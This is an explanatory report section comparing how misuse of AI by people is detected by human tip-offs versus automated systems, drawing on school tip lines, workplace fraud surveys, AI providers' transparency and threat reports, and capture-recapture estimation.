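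### Which barriers change when AI is involved?

AI misuse may be harder for bystanders to recognise because people have less experience of it. In *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026) surveyed 960 US adults in 2025 about scenarios involving a fictional AI tool. Roughly half read about an ordinary situation, such as using the tool for homework, and described what could go wrong. The rest also read what went wrong, and rated how likely something similar was in real life.

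Participants in the first group rarely mentioned malicious use and mostly thought of false or poor-quality answers. But the second group generally rated problems caused by how people use AI, which include malicious use, as more likely than other kinds. Many people may therefore find misuse believable once someone describes it, but not think of it themselves. If so, giving parents and teachers concrete examples would probably help more than general warnings about AI.

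The survey measured awareness of ways that AI can go wrong, and participants didn't have to recognise another person's misuse or decide whether to report it. Most scenarios asked them to imagine being the user, which Li and colleagues think may have made them less likely to see users as a source of harm. In the two scenarios written to show malicious use, students generated conspiracy theories in class and a journalist invented a fatal train accident. Neither is much like planning an attack or cloning a relative's voice. 93% of participants used generative AI themselves, so they probably knew more about it than the general public. We can't estimate from these results how many parents would recognise a dangerous chat if they saw one.

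A friend who hears a threat may be reassured by a laugh or a casual tone, but a bystander who reads such a chat hears neither. The text may also contain a date, a target or a weapon, all of which participants in the American study named as signs of a credible threat. But she could still assume the chat was for homework, and people in the German cases tended to look no further once they had found an ordinary explanation.

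Bystanders may also assume that the AI company has already dealt with the problem, as the two American students wrongly assumed their teachers had. They could also be wrong, since OpenAI banned the Tumbler Ridge attacker's account without telling the police. Friends have no way of knowing about a ban, just as those students had no way of knowing about the boy's gun. When Li and colleagues asked who should address the harms of generative AI, 48.9% of participants mentioned governments or regulators, 46.7% mentioned AI companies, and only 7.1% mentioned the general public. The question was about AI's harms in general, so the answers are only weak evidence of who participants would expect to report a dangerous user.

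Generative AI probably changes loyalty less than it changes other reasons for silence. A mother who finds her son's attack plan in a chatbot has the same reasons to protect him as one who finds it in a journal, and a student may want to protect a classmate who makes a deepfake. The target of a scam call usually has no such tie to the caller. Fear of retaliation could get worse when few people can see the chats. If a brother and sister share a laptop and she reports what he typed on it, he will easily guess that it was her.

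Adding the company as another place to report could add to the confusion about where to go. Reporting to it may also mean using an online form, which many people dislike. In the American study, 58% of participants ranked websites third or lower among ways to report, and 67% ranked apps that low. They preferred to report by telephone or in person, and some feared that nobody would answer an online report.

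Most participants also said they would first look for advice online. Some people will now ask a chatbot instead, and a worried sister who describes her brother's plan in detail may write a message that automated detection flags. One Muslim man in the study was already uneasy about searching Google for advice because he thought it would draw too much attention to him.

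## How well do school tip lines and workplace hotlines work?

School tip lines can get a report to local staff within minutes, and few of the reports are deliberately false. Nobody knows how many attacks they prevent. The evidence on workplace fraud is better. Tips uncover 43% of the cases that professional examiners investigate, and automated monitoring uncovers about 3%, though both figures exclude undiscovered fraud.

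### What happens to a school tip

Colorado set up a tip line called Safe2Tell in 2004, in response to the Columbine shooting. Anyone can submit a tip by phone, text, app or website without giving a name. Safe2Tell's *Annual Report 2024-2025 School Year* (2025) describes what happens after a tip is submitted.

Analysts at a state centre, where police and other agencies share information about threats, take the report. They can ask follow-up questions through an anonymous chat, but only about one tipster in six stays logged in to answer, so for most reports they have only what the person first typed or said. The analysts pass the report to a local team, usually within 1.7 minutes. If the tipster hasn't said which school a student attends, the state education department helps identify it.

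The local team always includes school district employees and police, and may include mental-health professionals. It investigates and decides what to do, and Safe2Tell has no say in the decision. The Colorado Attorney General's Office's *Record Safe2Tell reports reveal both progress and pain among Colorado youth* (2025) describes the programme as "an information pathway", not an emergency service. When the team finishes, it records the outcome on a form and closes the report so that the analysts know they can stop following up. Teams also close reports they could not confirm.

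The Colorado Attorney General's Office's *December Report 2025* (2026) describes a tip that was still being handled. Someone reported that a student had repeatedly talked about shooting teachers, classmates and himself or herself. Police did a welfare check and told the parents. The student said the remarks were a joke and denied any intention to kill. The school still kept the student out of class until a team could complete a threat assessment. A friend might well have accepted the student's explanation, as several did in the Bystander Study, but the local team had a procedure for checking it.

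According to the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Safe2Say Something Annual Report* (2025), crisis-centre analysts at the state's tip line, Safe2Say Something, triage each tip by labelling it "Life Safety" or "Non-Life Safety". They send it to the school and, when necessary, to local police through the county's emergency dispatchers. In the 2024–25 school year, 12.5% of tips were about life safety. Running the centre, including training and outreach, cost about $2 million, or roughly $62 a tip.

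### What people report

Safe2Tell received 29,302 reports in the 2025–26 school year, 6% fewer than the record set the year before. School safety was the largest category, with 5,177 reports, followed by mental health with 4,547 and bullying or harassment with 4,407, according to the attorney general's announcement in the Pagosa Springs Sun (*Safe2Tell sets record*, 2026). In response to the reports, schools and police notified parents more than 10,700 times, made 3,600 welfare checks and 46 arrests, and carried out 293 threat assessments, about one for every hundred reports.

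"School safety" sounds like a measure of violence, but the category also covers complaints about staff, buildings and school rules. The more detailed figures for 2024–25 show that such complaints made up just over half of it. The reports that did concern threats, weapons or attacks came to about 9% of the total:

| Subject of report, 2024–25 | Reports | Share of all 31,177 |
|---|---|---|
| Threats | 1,309 | 4.2% |
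| Guns | 752 | 2.4% |
| Planned school attack | 396 | 1.3% |
| Knives | 130 | 0.4% |
| Explosives | 84 | 0.3% |
| Other weapons | 40 | 0.1% |
| Total | 2,711 | 8.7% |

Adding assaults, fights, and dating and domestic violence brings the share to about 12%. Both figures are probably too low. Safe2Tell counts each report under one subject, so a tip about a bullied boy who talks of suicide and owns a gun might appear only under suicide. *Bullying, Suicide, Substance Use, and Mass Harm*, a study of overlapping concerns in one state's tips, lists this among the reasons that tip types are undercounted. Safe2Tell also puts repeat reports of a known concern in a separate category, which held 3,975 reports that year. Over a third of them arrived in September 2024, as did half of all reports of planned school attacks, so many of the repeats were probably about the same threats.

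A shooting at a high school in Georgia early that September may explain the surge. In Pennsylvania, tips about threats against schools rose 82% over the whole year, from 1,111 to 2,020. The attorney general's office suggests that publicity about school violence elsewhere had made people more cautious. A rise in tips therefore can't show that schools have become more dangerous. *From Exposure to Psychological Harm*, a review of research on bullying and school violence, adds that more reports after the launch of a trusted system can mean better detection.

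Tip lines have begun to receive reports of AI misuse. One of the more than 1,500 reports that Safe2Tell received in August 2026 was about an AI-generated explicit image (Allen, 2026, *Colorado students report bullying, threats, mental health concerns as school year begins*).

About 90% of the reports in 2024–25 came from bystanders, and the rest from people writing about themselves. Most reports came through the web. In Colorado, 78% came through a website and 16% by phone, and in Pennsylvania only 2% came by phone. The adults Eisenman and colleagues interviewed had ranked websites and apps low among the ways they would want to report, but they were imagining a violent friend or relative, whereas tip line users are often students concerned about bullying or vaping. People who dislike online forms may also never contact a tip line, and would then be missing from its records.

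### How many tips are false?

In 2025–26, Safe2Tell classed 1.8% of its reports as deliberately false. Another 0.6% were misuse, meaning that someone without malice reported something the line isn't meant for, such as a coach training the team too hard. In Pennsylvania, 3.1% of tips in 2024–25, or 1,025, were false or pranks. Analysts recognized 562 of these as pranks on arrival and put them in the school's account without alerting the school team. The other 463 looked credible enough to investigate, or came from someone who meant to cause harm or disruption. These more burdensome tips made up about 1.4% of all tips the line received.

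A tip line can receive few malicious reports and still receive many that are unfounded. Safe2Tell counts a report as valid if the person sent it in good faith, even when the local team finds it unfounded or has too little information to decide. In 2024–25, 2.2% of all reports to the programme were deliberately false, but recipients marked 620 of the 2,568 complaints about staff (24%) as unfounded. Complaints about staff may be harder to confirm than reports of a gun in a locker, so the 24% can't be used to estimate how often reports of violence are mistaken.

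The malicious share is also a minimum, because it includes only reports that the local team found out were lies. In one of Safe2Tell's examples, someone reported that a student had attacked another and broken the victim's arm. A staff member had seen the incident and knew that the supposed victim had fallen. Without that witness, the team might have recorded the report as unfounded or lacking information, and it would have counted as valid.

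Even so, these rates ease one concern about anonymous tip lines, that students will use them to get each other into trouble. A few do, but local teams handle thousands of reports a year and would probably have noticed by now if malicious tips were common enough to overwhelm the system.

### Do tip lines prevent attacks?

Tip lines publish counts of harm averted. Michigan's OK2SAY received more than 10,700 tips in 2025, and WGVU News' *Courage and Compassion* (2026) reports that police intervened in 41 weapons-related incidents before anyone was harmed. Pennsylvania credits its tips with the recovery of 28 weapons in 2024–25, about one for every 1,100 tips. These recoveries are documented, but we can only guess whether the owners would have used the weapons.

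It is also hard to know what would have happened without the tip line. Safe2Tell's annual report includes an incident at Ponderosa High School, where a teenager faced charges after staff or police found an explosive device in a backpack. The principal thanked students for reporting their concern "in person and on Safe2Tell". If they would have spoken to a teacher anyway, the school would have been warned without the tip line. In another case, a police officer in Steamboat Springs said that without Safe2Tell she might not have learned of a student's plan to harm others until it was too late. Her account is better evidence that the tip line made the difference, but it is one officer's judgement about what would have happened.

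Students who discover a plot often have an adult they could tell. Sandy Hook Promise's *Study Confirms School Shootings Are Preventable If You Know The Signs* reports that in the averted plots the Secret Service studied, half of the classmates who came forward told a teacher, coach or school police officer they trusted. A tip line probably helps most where students have no adult they trust, or fear that others will find out they told.

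The largest study of tips about guns, by Thulin and colleagues, examined about 18,000 tips made in a southeastern state over four years, from 2019 to 2023. The tips went to the Say Something Anonymous Reporting System, which Sandy Hook Promise runs in many states, and roughly a tenth involved firearms. According to *Securing schools, protecting minds*, a review of ways to keep weapons out of schools, the study found that the system led to 1,039 confirmed mental-health interventions, averted 38 acts of school violence and prevented six planned attacks. The 38 acts include cases where staff recovered a weapon on school grounds.

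These numbers come from records that local teams wrote after responding, and the study didn't include a comparison group of similar schools without the system. The study is good evidence that students report guns and that schools respond. Its weakest claim is that the system prevented attacks because, as with averted plots in general, some of the six plotters might have given up or been reported by another route.

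A randomised trial avoids both problems, because chance decides which schools get the programme and the other schools show what would have happened without it. Hsieh and colleagues ran one in 19 middle schools (*The Effectiveness of the Say-Something Anonymous Reporting System in Preventing School Violence*, 2022). They surveyed students over time about their attitudes to reporting and their exposure to violence, and found benefits on some measures. This is stronger evidence than any programme's own count, but it concerns self-reported everyday violence and willingness to report. Students in one school also share teachers and incidents, so the trial provides much less information than its number of students suggests.

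No trial of that size could measure an effect on planned attacks, because they are too rare. The Secret Service found 67 averted plots in 13 years, or about five a year, and the United States has roughly 100,000 public schools. Suppose that the true number of plots is a hundred times higher, at 500 a year. The expected number in 19 schools is then

500 ÷ 100,000 × 19 ≈ 0.1 a year

or one plot in ten years. Even a trial with 2,000 schools would expect only about ten plots a year, split between those with a tip line and those without. For the foreseeable future, then, the case for tip lines as a defence against planned attacks will rest on indirect evidence: students use them, schools act on what they receive, and some of the individual cases are convincing.

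There is somewhat better evidence on what schools do once they learn of a threat. Cornell, Allen and Fan (2012) ran a randomised trial of a threat assessment programme in 40 Virginia schools. Students who made threats at schools with the programme were more likely to receive counselling and less likely to get a long suspension. The trial was again too small to measure any effect on attacks. *An evaluation of completed and averted school shootings* cites the Secret Service's view that threat assessment programmes are the best practice for preventing targeted school violence, but this is expert advice rather than a measured result. Many of the people Eisenman and colleagues interviewed feared that a report would ruin someone's life. The trial is relevant to that fear because what happens to the person reported depends partly on the school's procedure, and schools can choose a milder one.

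### Threat assessment at work

A workplace threat assessment team usually includes people from human resources, security and the legal department, with an outside psychologist or other specialist to call on. It hears about a worrying employee from a supervisor, a colleague, a hotline or security staff. The team first decides whether the danger is immediate and, if so, calls the police. Otherwise, it gathers what different people know, such as a recent disciplinary hearing, a threat in the car park or talk of buying a gun, and judges how likely violence is. It may then offer counselling, put the employee on leave, change the locks or seek a court order, and it keeps reviewing the case.

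These pieces of information need to be brought together because each witness may have only one, as in many of the mass shootings that Schildkraut and colleagues studied. If a supervisor knows about an employee's grievance and someone on another shift heard a remark from the same employee, neither can connect the two unless both are reported to the same team.

ASIS and the Society for Human Resource Management, which represents personnel managers, published a joint American standard on workplace violence in 2011, and ASIS revised it in 2020. The standard recommends a team of this kind, several ways for employees to report, training in what to report, and protection from retaliation. California has turned some of this advice into law. Since July 2024, it has required most employers to have a written plan for preventing workplace violence, including a procedure for taking reports and a ban on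 retaliation against employees who make them.

Employees never formally report many incidents. In *Underreporting of Workplace Violence*, Arnetz and colleagues (2015) surveyed about 2,000 employees of an American hospital system and compared their answers with its electronic incident database. Of those who said they had experienced violence in the past year, 88% had not entered any incident in the database, but more than 45% had told someone informally, such as a supervisor. Employees were more likely to file a formal report if they were injured or lost time from work.

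The hospital figures cover violence that respondents had already experienced, much of it from patients, so they don't measure how often employees who fear a colleague stay silent. Reporting a patient is probably easier than reporting a colleague, but workers may also come to see blows from confused patients as part of the job. The more useful finding is that nearly half of those affected had told somebody. If the supervisors had passed this information on, the hospital would have known about far more violence than it had recorded in its database.

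Evidence that workplace teams prevent violence is limited and comes mostly from practitioners' experience. Employers have little reason to publish cases, and attacks by employees are too rare at any one company for a before-and-after comparison to be very informative.

### Tips against automated monitoring in fraud cases

Workplace fraud is far more common than workplace shootings, so it provides many more cases for comparing detection by people with detection by systems. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE) has collected cases from its members for 30 years. *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), the newest edition of ACFE's *Report to the Nations*, covers 2,402 cases that examiners investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. People commit occupational fraud when they misuse their jobs to enrich themselves at their employer's expense, for example by submitting false invoices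 or taking bribes.

| How the fraud first came to light | Share of cases | Typical (median) time before detection |
|---|---|---|
| Tip | 43% | 12 months |
| Internal audit | 15% | 12 months |
| Management review | 13% | 12 months |
| Document examination | 5% | 12 months |
| Account reconciliation | 5% | 8 months |
| By accident | 4% | 12 months |
| Automated transaction or data monitoring | 3% | 7 months |
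| Surveillance or monitoring | 2% | 6 months |
| Notification by police | 2% | 24 months |
| External audit | 2% | 18 months |
| Confession | 1% | 14 months |
| Other | 5% | not given |

Tips uncovered about 14 times as many frauds as automated monitoring. But the frauds caught by automated monitoring had typically run for seven months, compared with twelve for those uncovered by tips. Some of this difference in duration may come from the type of fraud. Software can compare every invoice with a list of approved suppliers on the day it arrives, whereas a bribe paid in cash leaves nothing in the accounts and may surface only when a colleague becomes suspicious.

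The 3% understates what software can do, partly because only 49% of the organisations were proactively monitoring or analysing their data when the fraud took place. If all the automated detections came from those organisations, the share among them would be about 6%. Internal auditors and managers also use software to choose what to examine, and a case that began that way could be recorded as found by audit or management review. Even if the true share for automated monitoring were several times higher, tips would still be well ahead.

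How far tips lead automated monitoring also depends somewhat on which cases are counted. A separate table of losses by detection method in the same publication covers only 1,044 cases. Tips account for 33% of those and automated monitoring for 5%, so the ratio falls from about 14 to about 7.

Employees sent 55% of the tips, customers 21% and vendors 11%, and 14% were anonymous (some cases fall into more than one category). A good share therefore came from outsiders, mostly people who did business with the organisation and could see that a bill or a delivery was wrong. Among whistleblowers who used a formal channel, 46% used a web form, 34% email and 23% a telephone hotline. Those who went to a person instead most often told their direct supervisor (32%), much as the hospital workers did.

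ACFE also found that 84% of the fraudsters had shown at least one behavioural red flag, such as living beyond their means. Since the typical fraud lasted a year, many colleagues evidently saw something and did not report it, or did not recognise it until afterwards. As with leakage, this figure comes from looking back at people already known to be guilty, so it does not show how common the same red flags are among honest employees.

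Organisations with a hotline had a median loss of $100,000, against $150,000 for those without, and detected the fraud after 12 months instead of 17. Other differences between the two groups probably explain some of this gap. Of the organisations with at least 100 employees, 85% had a hotline, compared with 24% of the smaller ones, and larger organisations also have more auditors and stricter controls. All 18 anti-fraud measures in the survey were associated with lower losses. Losses were 50% lower with a code of conduct and 33% lower with a hotline, but a code of conduct is unlikely to have halved losses by itself. Well-run organisations probably tend to have all of these measures at once.

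The figures on training need even more care. ACFE states that employees with fraud awareness training were more than twice as likely to submit a tip that exposed a fraud, because 71% of employee whistleblowers had received training and 29% had not. But 67% of the organisations in the study trained their employees, so even if training did nothing, about two-thirds of whistleblowers would have had it. A fairer comparison divides each group's share of the whistleblowers by its share of the organisations:

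(71 ÷ 67) ÷ (29 ÷ 33) ≈ 1.2

On this calculation, trained workforces produced about 20% more of these tips per case, rather than over 100% more. Part of the 20% could again come from differences between the organisations. These data don't show a large effect from training, though it may well help and is cheap.

The bigger limitation is how the cases are selected. Certified examiners choose to submit cases they have worked on, and ACFE acknowledges that these don't represent all occupational fraud. The cases also include only frauds that somebody detected. Suppose a group of companies suffers 1,000 frauds and discovers 300 of them. If tips expose 43% of the 300, they expose 129, or about 13% of the total. The real number of undiscovered frauds is unknown, so no one can calculate the chance that a tip will expose a given fraud from the 43%.

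The selection of cases could also overstate or understate the role of tips. Tips may be over-represented because an accusation against a named person usually requires an investigation, which is an examiner's job. When software blocks a suspicious payment within seconds, there may be no loss and no need for an examiner, so the survey misses the success. But the survey also misses cases where a supervisor hears a rumour and quietly dismisses the culprit.

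### What carries over to AI misuse

School tip lines and fraud hotlines work mainly because the tipster knows the person they're reporting or sees what that person does. That should hold for some AI misuse. A classmate may know who made a fake nude image, and an accountant may notice that a voice message from the boss doesn't fit how the boss normally approves payments. It won't hold for a scammer abroad whom no one around the victim has met, or for a user who discusses an attack only with a chatbot.

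In both systems, the recipient of a report is also close to the person it concerns. Safe2Tell's analysts send each report to a school, where staff know the student's timetable, friends and parents. A tip about an anonymous account that posts AI-generated threats may not identify a town, let alone a school. If the tipster can name the person, though, an existing tip line can handle the report much like any other, because the local team can visit a student or call the parents without knowing which software was involved.

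The people who receive reports also need the authority to act on them. A school can search a locker, and an employer can suspend someone or examine its financial records. But neither can read a student's or employee's private chatbot conversations unless that person shows them or they are on a device or account the school or employer controls. A local team may therefore have to judge an AI-related threat without the most informative evidence, or ask the police to obtain it.

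School tip lines also have the advantage of being familiar to students, which AI companies can't easily copy. Colorado prints Safe2Tell's details on public school students' identity cards, and Pennsylvania trained about 524,000 students in one year. Few people have had similar training in how to report a dangerous chatbot user.

The 43% and 3% are a poor forecast for AI misuse. About half of the defrauded organisations had no proactive monitoring, while a large AI provider can scan every conversation on its service. Accounting software has to infer a motive from payments, but a chatbot user may state it in writing. Colleagues see a fraudster at work every day, whereas a chatbot user may leave nothing for a friend to notice. All three differences would raise the share of misuse that automated systems catch, at least on services that a provider monitors, but reports from people would matter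 more for open-weight models.

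## How much AI misuse do published figures credit to systems and to people?

Nobody appears to have published an overall ratio of AI misuse caught by systems to that reported by people. The closest figures credit systems far more than people. Software accounts for at least 97% of one AI company's child-safety reports, and online platforms recorded 98% of their decisions about synthetic media in the EU as taken on their own initiative. In workplace fraud, by contrast, tips uncover far more cases than automated monitoring does. Part of the contrast arises because AI providers and platforms count what they did on their own services, so their figures miss cases where a friend calls the police or a victim complains to a bank.

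### Bans and child-safety reports

From January to June 2026, Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude, banned 11.4 million accounts. It didn't break the total down by detection route, so readers can't tell how many bans outsiders prompted. If they had prompted one in every thousand, that would be 11,400 bans.

The total doesn't measure the number of dangerous users either. Anthropic can ban an account for breaking its commercial terms or its rules on which countries it serves, as well as for harmful use. One person can open many accounts, and some bans are mistakes (Anthropic reversed about 42,000 on appeal).

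Anthropic gives more detail about the reports it sent to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children in the same six months:

| Type of report | Reports | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Hash matching | 12,614 | 84% |
| Classifier for new abuse images | 2,018 | 13% |
| Other child exploitation | 193 | 1% |
| Not in any listed group | 254 | 2% |
| Total | 15,079 | 100% |

The first two rows each name a detection method and together make up 97% of the total. The third row describes subjects such as grooming, trafficking or an imminent risk to a child, so those reports could have begun with software or with a person. Anthropic's three groups add up to 14,825 reports, and it doesn't explain the other 254. Even if people had prompted every report in the third row and all 254 unexplained ones, people would account for only 3% of the total.

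This is the clearest split that any AI provider has given, but much of it may have little to do with generative AI. Hash matching finds only known images, so 84% of the reports began when a user uploaded one. The same file could have triggered the same match on an email or storage service. The classifier's 2,018 reports are more relevant to generative AI because they could include newly made deepfakes, though they could also include real photographs that nobody had catalogued. Bystanders had little chance to report any of these uploads, since hardly anyone sees what another person uploads to a chatbot.

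OpenAI made 126,597 reports to the same centre over the same period, covering 126,226 pieces of content, but does not say how many came from each detection route. Because it scans the images and videos that users upload, software probably prompted most of these reports. OpenAI's total is more than eight times Anthropic's, but the totals can't be used to tell which company has more misuse or catches more of it, because the two differ in how many people use them and in how much those people do with images and video.

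### What the EU's figures count

The Digital Services Act requires companies to publish how many notices they received and how often they acted on their own initiative. OpenAI and Anthropic both filled in the EU's standard spreadsheets for 2025. The counts of notices and own-initiative actions don't measure comparable things, so dividing one by the other doesn't show how much misuse people caught relative to systems.

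Some of the cases that OpenAI counts as "own initiative" moderation may have begun with a report from a person. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* defines the term as moderation that no notice or government order preceded, but it also describes these measures as "both proactive and reactive enforcement". In its report for 2024, OpenAI explained that it could learn of a possible violation through its own detection, a user's report or a report from outside, and it described all three in the section on own-initiative moderation.

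The figures also use different units. OpenAI can take several actions against one piece of content, such as removing it and closing the account, and it counts each action separately. Suppose software finds 60 violating items and OpenAI takes two actions on each, while outsiders send 40 notices about 40 other items. Software found 60% of the items, but comparing 120 actions with 40 notices would put its share at 75%. Duplicate notices can cause the opposite error, because ten classmates who report the same fake image may send ten notices. OpenAI also records warnings as suspensions of service, so its suspension figures include people who could still use ChatGPT.

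Comparing individual categories doesn't solve this. OpenAI sorts notices by what the sender alleged, but it acts on what its reviewers decide. If someone reports an image as harassment but the reviewer treats it as sexual content, the notice and the action fall into different categories.

The reports are also incomplete. OpenAI's report covers users in the EU and includes ChatGPT, its search function, the customised versions that people build and share, a developer forum and the first version of the Sora video generator. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers only the parts of Claude.ai that fall under the act, from May to December 2025. Its figures include web addresses that an outside search company blocked on Anthropic's instructions, which aren't misuse by Claude's users. Anthropic also notes that the EU's format doesn't always suit a service like Claude.ai.

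The format was designed for services where people publish things. A stranger can see a public post and send a notice about it, but can't see a private conversation. A sister worried about her brother's plans may also have no specific illegal content to point to. Providers could therefore receive very few notices about planned violence even if many relatives were worried.

The largest set of EU figures on synthetic media comes from the platforms where people post it. When a platform restricts a user's content, the Digital Services Act requires it to give the user a statement of reasons and send a copy to a public database. *When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?* (Sekwenz, 2026) examined the statements that platforms had marked as concerning synthetic media between September 2023 and April 2026. In 150.1 million of the 153.1 million statements (98.02%), platforms recorded that they had acted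 on their own initiative. Notices from users and from trusted flaggers, which are organisations whose notices platforms must handle first, accounted for a marginal share.

Facebook and Instagram submitted nearly 98% of these statements, so the result mainly describes one company, Meta. The label also shows only the kind of content involved, so an AI-generated advert removed as spam would still count. Even 2% of the total is about three million decisions, so people may have prompted a great many of them despite their small share.

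There are also doubts about the data. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) checked whether eight large platforms' first standardised reports agreed with 630 million statements in the database. The platforms varied in quality, but all eight had problems, and some had given conflicting information in the two places. The paper also cites earlier work showing that Facebook, Instagram and X reported heavy use of fully automated moderation in their transparency reports, but described the corresponding actions in the database as not fully automated. So even if Meta did act on its own initiative in nearly every case, it isn't clear how often software rather than staff made the decision.

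Better figures may become available for ChatGPT. The European Commission designated it as a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026, which brings stricter duties from January 2027. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) explains that these include independent audits, and that approved researchers will be able to request data about serious risks. A researcher could ask OpenAI how it learned of its misuse cases. But the designation concerns search, whose 159.1 million EU users are only some of the people who use ChatGPT there. It is not yet settled whether the rules will also apply to conversations that involve no web search.

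### How threat investigations began

OpenAI also publishes threat reports, which describe groups of accounts it has banned and what they were doing. These reports contain far fewer cases, but they sometimes mention what prompted an investigation. *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) has seven case studies, and *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) describes two more groups of accounts.

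OpenAI mentions an outside tip in only one of the nine cases. It began investigating an account that wrote articles about African politics "following a lead from Meta". The user's work had appeared on Facebook pages that posed as African news outlets. Meta is a large platform with its own detection systems, so this case may not have involved an ordinary member of the public.

OpenAI doesn't mention how the investigations of the other eight began, but that isn't evidence that software found them. A company has good reason to keep its methods private, because later groups could use the information to avoid a ban. One in nine is therefore better read as a minimum for outside tips than as an estimate of how common they are.

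The two scam cases show how little can be inferred. In one, a network that probably operated from Cambodia used ChatGPT to run a fake dating agency aimed at young men in Indonesia. OpenAI's main evidence was what the scammers typed into ChatGPT, which no victim could have seen. It included status reports that listed each victim and the amount the scammers hoped to extract. Some users gave their occupation as "scammer" when they asked for tax advice.

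In the other case, scammers posed as lawyers and as the FBI's internet crime centre, and charged fraud victims for help recovering their money. The FBI and at least one impersonated law firm issued public warnings, so people outside OpenAI had also noticed the scheme. OpenAI doesn't explain whether these warnings led it to the accounts.

Two of OpenAI's case studies from October 2025 leave unclear whether OpenAI found the accounts by following up security companies' published findings, or found them first and recognised the hacking groups afterwards. *Cyber Operation* (2025), about phishing, describes accounts whose activity overlapped with public reports by the security companies Proofpoint and Volexity on two hacking groups. In at least one instance, an email address used to open a ChatGPT account had reportedly also sent phishing messages. A second case study, also titled *Cyber Operation*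 (2025), covers Korean-language accounts that sought help with malware and whose activity overlapped with a report by Trellix, another security company.

Threat reports are also a poor sample of the misuse that friends and relatives might notice. OpenAI chooses which cases to publish, and six of the nine from 2026 were covert influence campaigns. None of the nine was about someone planning an attack or making sexual images of a classmate.

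### What incident databases and social media posts add

Public collections of AI incidents have the opposite bias from providers' records. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes the two best known. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, uses language models to gather incidents from international news and has catalogued more than 17,000. Contributors to the AI Incident Database have submitted over 1,600 reports from news, industry and academic sources.

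An incident can enter either database only after someone has made it public, so cases that ended in a private ban are missing. Counting detection routes in these databases would therefore overstate people's share of detections, as it does in collections of averted school plots. The databases are more useful for finding individual cases, which researchers can trace through court records to whoever noticed first.

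Rowe and colleagues looked instead at what people write about AI unprompted. They used a language model to search 5.7 million Reddit posts from January 2025 to June 2026, and it flagged 575,000 that seemed to be about harm from AI. In a sample the researchers checked, 70% of the flagged posts had been classified correctly, which suggests the true figure is nearer 400,000. They point out that complaints to companies can miss some of these harms, because AI affects many people who don't use the product.

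Most of these posts aren't bystander reports of misuse. They include complaints about employers adopting AI too early, worries about privacy, and grief after a company discontinued an AI companion. To find cases where someone else used AI to cause harm, a researcher would need to know who was using the tool. The researchers used a model to identify the user in every post, but only 67% of the labels that they checked were right. This was the least reliable of the six kinds of information they extracted, largely because many posts were too vague for people to classify either.

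A post also doesn't show whether its author told anyone who could act, such as the police or the provider. Someone who posts to ask for advice or to warn others may also have made a report. Researchers can use the Reddit data to see which harms people are starting to notice, but not to count how many reports they make. Reddit's users are younger and more often male and American than the public, and the study left out comments, where a friend or relative might have added what they knew.

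### Estimating the cases that nobody found

Every count so far covers only misuse that people or systems detected. Capture-recapture, which ecologists use to count fish, is a way to estimate the rest. They catch some fish, mark them, release them and later make a second catch. If a fifth of the second catch has marks, the first catch probably contained about a fifth of the fish in the lake.

Lists of misuse cases can take the place of the two catches. Suppose that in one year systems find 200 cases and people report 50, with 10 cases on both lists. These numbers are invented. Systems found 10 of the 50 cases that people reported, or 20%. If they found 20% of all other cases too, then their 200 cases are a fifth of the total:

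estimated total = 200 × 50 ÷ 10 = 1,000

The two lists contain 200 + 50 − 10 = 240 different cases, so the estimate implies that 760 went undetected. Systems caught 20% of the estimated total and people caught 5%. The list sizes alone show that systems found four times as many cases as people did, but the overlap is needed to estimate that both routes missed most cases.

A small overlap makes the estimate uncertain. If chance had put 7 cases on both lists instead of 10, the estimate would be about 1,430, and with 13 it would be about 770. False alarms also distort it. If 100 of the systems' 200 cases were false alarms, none of them on the people's list, the correct estimate would be 100 × 50 ÷ 10 = 500.

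The bigger difficulty is that the method assumes the lists are independent, meaning that a case on one list is no more or less likely than any other to be on the other. That is doubtful for AI misuse. Someone careless enough to describe an attack openly to a chatbot may also boast to his friends. Suppose there really are 1,000 cases, of which 200 involve careless people and 800 involve careful ones:

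| Group | Real cases | Systems find | People report | On both lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careless | 200 | 120 (60%) | 30 (15%) | 18 |
| Careful | 800 | 80 (10%) | 20 (2.5%) | 2 |
| Total | 1,000 | 200 | 50 | 20 |

Systems still find 200 cases and people still report 50, but the overlap has doubled to 20. The estimate is now 200 × 50 ÷ 20 = 500, half the true number. Within each group the lists are independent, so estimating each group separately would correctly give 200 and 800. But a researcher would first have to know who was careful, and the estimate for the larger group would rest on only two overlapping cases.

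A report through one route can also lead to a report through the other. If OpenAI's Trusted Contact feature alerts a friend who then calls the police, the case appears on both lists because of a single detection. Treating the two entries as independent would again make the estimate too low.

Dependence can push the estimate up instead. A person who confides in a chatbot may feel less need to confide in a friend, and a person whose relative calls the police may be arrested before typing anything that software would flag. Either way, fewer cases reach both lists. If the overlap in the first example fell to 4, the estimate would rise to 2,500, even though the number of real cases hadn't changed.

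No provider has published the information needed to try this. It requires matching individual cases across the lists, which can't be done from totals. A provider may know a user only by an email address, while the police have a name and a school has a worried classmate's description. Matching is sometimes possible, as the email address in the phishing case shows, but it would mean sharing personal details about people who may have done nothing wrong. The lists would also need to use the same definition of a case. A provider might count one man with six banned accounts as six cases, while the police count him as one.

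The estimate can also leave out misuse that no provider can see. Suppose that, besides the 1,000 cases in the first example, another 1,000 involve open-weight models running on people's own computers. Systems can't find any of these. If the people's list contains only reports sent to providers, it won't include them either, since there is little point in reporting someone to a company whose service he didn't use. The estimate would then stay at 1,000, although the true number is 2,000.

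A list of reports to the police would be better, because it could include both kinds of case. If people reported 5% of the open-weight cases, the same share as of the others, their list would grow from 50 to 100 while the overlap stayed at 10. The estimate would then be 200 × 100 ÷ 10 = 2,000, which is the true total. But if they reported only 2.5% of the open-weight cases, the list would grow to 75 and the estimate would be 1,500. Nobody could tell from the lists which estimate was closer to the truth, because there is no second list of open-weight cases.

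## Who noticed first when people used chatbots to plan violence?

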